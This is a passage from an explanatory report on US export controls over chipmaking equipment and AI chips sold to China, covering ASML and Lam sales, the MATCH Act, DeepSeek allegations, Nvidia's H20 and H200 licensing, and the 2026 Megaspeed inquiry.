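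Lam Research's sales to companies already on a list fell by about $900 million between 2023 and 2024. Over the same period, its sales to all the companies that were on a list by February 2025 rose by $2 billion, to $3.7 billion. The committee inferred that Lam may have moved $2 billion of business to substitutes that Washington had not yet listed. But its figures imply that sales to the companies listed later rose by nearly $3 billion, enough to offset the $900 million decline and still raise the total by $2 billion. New listings therefore did little to reduce the total, though the figures don't show that Lam steered customers around the rules, since Chinese demand was growing quickly anyway.

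Chipmaking machines can be moved after they are sold, or used to make more advanced chips than the seller expected. In late 2023 the Dutch government restricted exports of ASML's three most advanced deep ultraviolet immersion machines, which print circuit patterns on chips. Chinese companies then nearly tripled their orders for an older model, the NXT:1980i, which needed a licence only for certain advanced plants. Buyers said they wanted it for less advanced chips, but it can also make 7-nanometre chips like the one in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro. By 2024 China was buying 70% of the immersion machines ASML sold, up from 26% in 2022.

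The committee thought that officials could not keep up by adding companies to the Entity List. Chinese companies can help one another without ownership ties, it argued, and state-owned firms accounted for 69% of the five sellers' Chinese revenue in 2024. It cited the Dutch ban on ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines as a countrywide ban that had held. China still has no commercially viable replacement for those machines.

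The proposed ban would reach much further than that one. It would cover equipment for making both advanced chips and what the committee calls foundational chips, from just above 14 or 16 nanometres up to 40. Manufacturers use these older types in cars, factory machinery and weapons. The committee also wanted controls on parts, so that China could not easily assemble its own machines. If the Dutch and Japanese governments would not agree, it wanted Washington to use the Foreign Direct Product Rule to control their companies' sales.

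Mark Dougherty, president of Tokyo Electron's US unit, told Reuters that the industry's sales to China had already begun to fall in 2025, partly because of new regulations. He welcomed more coordination between the US and Japanese governments but did not endorse the ban in the comments Reuters reported. The committee's figures for early 2025 also suggested a possible fall in sales to listed companies. The committee could not tell whether the fall would last or whether customers were delaying purchases until later in the year.

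The committee quoted the companies' own executives to argue that the companies could survive without China. Peter Wennink, a former chief executive of ASML, had said that if China could not expand, others would build the chip plants elsewhere after perhaps "a temporary hiccup". His argument covers ASML's revenue, but not the fear that a ban would create a protected market for ASML's Chinese rivals. The committee replied that Beijing was already spending as much on those rivals as they could absorb. Yet Chinese equipment makers' share of their home market rose from 6% in 2020 to 14% in 2023, while Washington was tightening its controls. Beijing's subsidies and lost access to foreign machines could each explain part of the rise, and the report does not separate their effects.

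### The MATCH Act

In 2026 a bipartisan bill, the MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware), proposed countrywide limits. It would bar ASML from selling or servicing chipmaking machines in China, putting up to $9 billion in sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). These machines need regular maintenance, so the servicing ban would affect equipment that Chinese plants already own.

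In July lawmakers moved to add it to the annual defence bill, along with two measures on AI chips. The defence bill is useful for this because Congress passes one every year. Beijing called the curbs a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

Among US allies, the Netherlands has resisted the bill most strongly. In November its government called the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told the Dutch parliament that the restrictions went "far, far too far" and might end ASML's business in China (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). Parliament then wrote to Congress that Washington risked undermining the technological lead it wanted to protect (The Hague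 Insider, 2026, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*).

The objections did not stop the bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His approval was the last that leaders needed to attach the measures to the defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress had not passed the package by 5 December.

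### Approved listings that Commerce did not publish

While Congress worked on countrywide rules, Commerce had stopped adding names to the Entity List. On 16 June 2026, Karen Freifeld reported in Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* that a committee of officials from several departments had approved more than 100 companies for the list in 2025, including CXMT and DeepSeek, but that Commerce had never published their names. One source said at least 75 of the companies were Chinese firms working on advanced chips, chipmaking equipment or AI models.

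Commerce had last added anyone to the Entity List in October 2025. Philip Luck, a supply chain researcher at CSIS, told Freifeld that the gap since then was the longest in more than a decade. Her sources said that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible for BIS, had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 for fear of raising tensions with Beijing. BIS did not directly explain the gap but said it used many tools, including the Entity List, every day.

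The delay is a practical problem for American exporters, who may have no other way of knowing that a little-known customer worries the government. One of Reuters' sources gave the example of Chinese companies that had supplied Russian drones recovered in Poland. The delay also strengthens the committee's case for countrywide rules, which would apply even if Commerce was unwilling to name a particular firm.

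China's foreign ministry responded by criticising the Entity List in general. *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted experts who called the reported pause a positive signal for relations. Washington's caution about the Entity List did not prevent retaliation over the Pentagon's list, which kept growing. On 22 June China barred exports of goods with both civilian and military uses to ten American entities, saying it was responding to new additions to the Pentagon's list (Xinhua's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026)).

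There appear to have been no reports of new Entity List additions between June and early December. On 9 November China extended its suspension of trade penalties on certain American companies for only two months, under an understanding reached in talks with Washington, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026). Beijing must decide in January 2027 whether to extend it again.

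## 2025 to 2026: DeepSeek, Nvidia's sales to China and the dispute with the Trump administration

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek unsettled officials in Washington with an AI model that it said matched leading American ones at a fraction of the cost. Its engineers might have made unusually good use of chips they could buy legally, but the select committee suspected that the company had obtained restricted chips despite the export controls.

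### The committee's DeepSeek report

On 16 April 2025 Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi published *DeepSeek Unmasked*. They alleged that DeepSeek sent American users' data to China through infrastructure connected to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company, and adjusted its answers to suit the Chinese Communist Party. They thought it had very probably trained its model on the outputs of American models without permission, and said it reportedly used tens of thousands of Nvidia chips that the United States had by then restricted.

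The word "currently" matters because Nvidia could sell the H800 to China until October 2023 and the H20 until the month of the report. DeepSeek could therefore have bought large numbers of both legally.

The two lawmakers also wrote to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, asking how his company's chips had come to power DeepSeek's models. According to *Nvidia Faces House Panel Probe Over Alleged Supply To China's DeepSeek* (Shanthi M, 2025), they said DeepSeek's abilities suggested that loopholes or indirect supply routes might still exist. They inferred this from the quality of the model and still needed evidence about the chips themselves.

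### The June 2025 story by Martina and Nellis

Two months later Reuters reported what a US official believed about those chips. The Bangkok Post's copy, *DeepSeek aids China’s military, evades export ban*, names both reporters (Martina and Nellis, 2025). A longer copy in Air Freight News, *DeepSeek aids China’s military and evaded export controls, US official says*, credits only Reuters. Most of the allegations came from one senior State Department official, who spoke on condition of anonymity.

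The official said DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue. Anyone, including the PLA, can download DeepSeek's models, so military use alone would not show that the company had helped. But the official said this support went beyond open access to the models and that DeepSeek had provided technology services to PLA research institutions.

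As evidence, the official said that procurement records for the PLA and related defence organisations mentioned DeepSeek more than 150 times. Reuters could not independently verify the records. Even if the count is right, some of the mentions could come from buyers who wanted equipment that runs a free DeepSeek model, which they could use without the company's involvement.

The official also accused DeepSeek of sharing user information with Beijing's surveillance apparatus. Martina and Nellis noted that Chinese law requires companies to hand over data on request and mentioned the lawmakers' earlier claim about China Mobile. DeepSeek did not respond to questions about its privacy practices.

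The official said DeepSeek had "sought to use" shell companies in Southeast Asia to evade chip export controls, but declined to say whether it had succeeded or to describe the companies. Both headlines went further than the official did, using "evaded" in one and "evades" in the other.

The official said that DeepSeek had access to "large volumes" of restricted H100s, which could mean that it possessed the chips or rented them. At the time, Chinese companies could legally use restricted Nvidia chips in data centres in many other countries, unless the company was on a US blacklist or the chip exporter knew that it was helping to develop weapons of mass destruction. The official said DeepSeek was also seeking such remote access.

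Three other unnamed sources gave firmer support for a breach. They told Reuters that DeepSeek had H100s obtained after the US ban, though far fewer than the 50,000 that the head of another AI company had claimed. Reuters could not verify the number. Nvidia replied that its review indicated DeepSeek had used "lawfully acquired H800 products, not H100". Neither account settles the matter, because the sources were anonymous and Nvidia may have known little about where its chips went after it sold them.

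US officials had not alleged that Nvidia knew of any work by DeepSeek for the Chinese military. The official had "nothing to announce" when asked about new controls or sanctions on DeepSeek.

The Taipei Times left the dispute over H100s out of its version, omitting both the three sources and the H800 reply. That version ended with Nvidia's general statement that it did not support companies that broke the rules.

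The military allegation reappeared in January 2026 in the headline of Nellis's story on Moolenaar's letter about Nvidia and DeepSeek. The headline attributed to a lawmaker the claim that DeepSeek's models were "later used by China's military". This claim is in one way weaker than the official's, because the PLA could use the models without DeepSeek's help. Commerce had never published DeepSeek's approved Entity List entry, so the government never set out its evidence in public.

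### Moolenaar's case against AI chip sales

In July 2025 the Trump administration reversed its restriction on the H20 and told Nvidia that it would grant licences. Moolenaar objected in a letter to Lutnick that month, arguing that the H20 far outperformed chips China could make itself, particularly for inference (running a trained model). The H20 was weak by American standards, but Moolenaar thought officials should compare it with what Chinese companies would otherwise have.

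He then used that comparison to propose a rule he called a "rolling technical threshold". American companies could sell China only chips slightly better than the ones Chinese companies could mass-produce. The limit would rise as Chinese chips improved. American chips would still attract some Chinese buyers without giving them a large jump in performance.

Since a buyer can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, Moolenaar also wanted to cap China's total computing power at 10% of the US level. Chips made in China would count toward the cap, so American exports could supply only the remainder. If Chinese production alone exceeded the cap, Washington could stop its own exports but could not enforce the limit. Officials would also need good estimates of Chinese production, and Commerce had struggled to judge even SMIC's output in 2023.

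But in December 2025 Trump allowed sales of the H200. In the letter that Nellis reported, Moolenaar (2025), the committee's Republican chairman, warned of "potentially millions of chips that are generations beyond" China's own capabilities. He asked for a briefing by 15 January on the evidence behind the decision. Roy (2025) reported for Bloomberg, in *Nvidia H200 Chip Decision Subject of House China Panel Inquiry*, that Moolenaar also professed full commitment to the president's vision for American AI and argued that the sales risked undercutting an advantage Trump had won in his first term.

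In a January 2026 letter to Lutnick, Moolenaar cited documents Nvidia had given the committee and said that Nvidia engineers had helped DeepSeek train its models more efficiently on H800s. The letter acknowledged that there had been no public sign of military use at the time, and that Nvidia had treated DeepSeek as an ordinary commercial partner. The letter therefore supports an argument for stricter rules better than an accusation of wrongdoing. Nvidia replied that China had more than enough domestic chips for its military, and that it would be foolish for the military to depend on American technology.

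### Krishnamoorthi and the revenue deal

Krishnamoorthi shared Moolenaar's concern about the H20 and attacked the August 2025 deal that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. He said that the administration could not treat the same exports as both a security threat and a source of revenue, and that the deal would signal to China and US allies that American security principles were for sale.

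His objection is hard to answer on security grounds. The payment did not make the H20 any safer, and if the chip was already safe to sell, the government had no security reason to take a share. The share could still be defended as a way for taxpayers to profit from sales that officials would have allowed anyway, but it would give the government a financial interest in approving more sales.

### The case for selling

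Nvidia, Lutnick and David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, argued that refusing to sell chips to China could damage American security in the long run. AI developers write their programs around a chip company's software, and they have to redo part of that work if they change supplier. If Chinese developers keep using Nvidia's chips, they have less reason to improve the tools for Huawei's. In July 2025 Lutnick said the United States should sell China its fourth-best chips and keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

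Sacks stressed Huawei's revenue. He argued that a ban would give Huawei the whole Chinese market, and with it the money and experience to build better chips and sell them abroad. The United States would then have lost the Chinese market and created a rival in other countries. Nvidia could cite its own position as an example, having told Martina and Nellis in June 2025 that it was "effectively out" of China's data centre market, leaving it to competitors such as Huawei.

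This argument is strongest if Huawei can make more chips than it can sell, because every Nvidia sale then takes a customer from Huawei. If Huawei already sells every chip it can make, Nvidia's chips mostly add to China's total supply, as Moolenaar feared. SMIC's difficulties with advanced production suggest that production limits were holding down Huawei's sales, though that could change within a few years.

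Beijing's behaviour complicates both positions. In December 2025 Sacks said China appeared to be rejecting the H200 because it wanted independence in semiconductors. A government with that aim will not let its companies depend on Nvidia for long. But if Chinese companies don't buy the chips, China also won't receive the millions of H200s that Moolenaar warned about. By February 2026 Nvidia had still sold no H200s to China.

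### The January 2026 rule

BIS issued its H200 rule on 13 January 2026, two days before Moolenaar's deadline for a briefing. Officials would now judge applications to sell the H200 and similar or weaker chips to China case by case, rather than presume that they should refuse. The rule set several conditions:

- The seller must certify that there are enough of the chips for American customers.
- A chip's total sales to China may not exceed half of its sales to US customers.
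- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they go to China.
- The Chinese buyer must have adequate security procedures and may not use the chips for military purposes.

The volume limit is much looser than Moolenaar's. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s in the United States, it could sell up to 500,000 to China, regardless of how much other computing power China had. The ban on military use is also hard to enforce, because officials in Washington cannot easily see what a Chinese data centre is running.

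The testing condition also gave the administration a way to collect the 25% of H200 revenue that Trump wanted. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan and had to be imported for testing in an American laboratory. The administration imposed a 25% tariff on such imports the next day.

### The Megaspeed inquiry

By November 2026 the committee's attention had moved from chips Nvidia sold openly to chips that may have reached China through Megaspeed, a cloud computing company and Nvidia customer in Singapore. Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026).

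The Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026) confirmed the outline of the case in a joint statement on 17 November. Commerce had opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In June 2025 BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. It had announced no charges by 1 December, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

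| Question | What the joint statement confirmed | Allegation or press report | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Megaspeed send chips to China illegally? | An investigation, but no finding | US investigators suspect that it may have | Megaspeed says it obeys US export law. Huang says it did not divert chips, to the best of his knowledge |
| Was Alice Huang a Chinese agent? | Nothing | US authorities suspect so | China denies it. Huang says he did not believe she was |
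| Did Megaspeed get Nvidia chips after June 2025? | Nvidia put it on a "no sell" list that month | Bloomberg found $787 million of later imports | Nvidia says it cut Megaspeed off |
| Did Nvidia interfere with the investigation? | Nothing | A Commerce official says Nvidia contacted investigators in August 2025, citing Kessler's permission | Nvidia says it consults officials for guidance. BIS says it acts "strictly by the book" |

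*Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the later imports, which do not necessarily contradict Nvidia, because other companies build servers around its chips and sell them on. Company records reviewed by Reuters suggest such a route. They include an $804 million order for Nvidia's GB300 systems from a supplier linked to Inspur, a Chinese server maker. *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the records cover $13.3 billion of hardware deals and also show $3.6 billion in deposits from a unit of the Chinese internet company Alibaba. The deposits suggest a large Chinese customer but do not show where the chips were, since Alibaba could have been paying to use them outside China.

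Huang at first defended Nvidia's relationship with Megaspeed as "normal and not unusual". In an interview on 29 October, he said that Nvidia had checked all of Megaspeed's Nvidia chips and "counted every one", according to *Nvidia CEO says ties with Megaspeed were normal* (2026).

Moolenaar and the chairmen of the House foreign affairs and intelligence committees had first asked Huang for a closed briefing on 4 November. He agreed to their later requests only after Republicans threatened a subpoena, according to CBS News' *Ex-Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang agrees to testify*. Before he appeared, NVIDIA reinstated him as president and chief executive on 23 November, saying that input from senior US officials had satisfied the board that he posed no security risk. A committee of independent directors is still investigating whether a foreign intelligence service targeted him.

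### What Huang told the committees

Huang answered questions under oath for about 12 hours on 1 December. In a written statement, he said he believed Nvidia had followed export law and had not sold restricted chips to customers it thought would divert them to China. According to *Willful blindness* (Curi, 2026), he also repeated the argument that excluding American companies would help Huawei, but accepted that national security must determine which sales the government allows.

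Huang was much less informative about Megaspeed. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) lists things he did not know or recall, including how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made and why it had stopped selling. These answers fit poorly with his October assurance that Nvidia had counted every chip, although a chief executive might not remember a sales figure. Huang said Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, was responsible for export compliance and checks on customers. The committees questioned Teter the next day.

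In 2025 Huang had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He now said he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny them. But by the foreign affairs committee's own account, he refused to say whether he stood by the 2025 remark, so Republicans overstated the change when they said he had "recanted".

The two parties also responded differently to the interview. Moolenaar said that Nvidia did not take national security seriously. Khanna said he had learned that Vice President JD Vance had called Nvidia's board to urge Huang's return. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the foreign affairs committee, said the White House had given Huang guidance about his testimony. The chairmen released the transcript on 4 December. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) includes excerpts chosen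 to show Huang's ignorance of Chinese espionage.

They also called for export control legislation before the end of the year. In November the House Select Committee on China had named four bills that the chairmen wanted in the annual defence bill, and had called the Megaspeed affair a "prime example" of why Congress needed them. The affair supports some of the bills more than others. The Chip Security Act would help officials check where chips are, which matters if Megaspeed smuggled them. The Remote Access Security Act would let the government control the rental of chips to Chinese customers abroad. The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress a say over chip sales to China, but smuggling is already illegal. The MATCH Act concerns chipmaking equipment, which Megaspeed is not accused of handling.

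Martina's byline does not appear on the Megaspeed stories described here. Reuters reported on 21 November that Meeks and another Democrat, Sydney Kamlager-Dove, had opened their own inquiry into whether Nvidia had influenced the Commerce investigation. AsiaOne's copy of the story, *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* (2026), has a New York dateline and names no reporter.

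That inquiry may outlast the select committee, whose mandate ends with the current Congress in January 2027. The committee will continue only if the new Democratic majority renews it, and the Democrats could then choose its chairman, so Moolenaar will lose the post either way. The foreign affairs committee is permanent, and if Meeks becomes its chairman, he could use subpoenas rather than letters to pursue the questions he has put to Lutnick.
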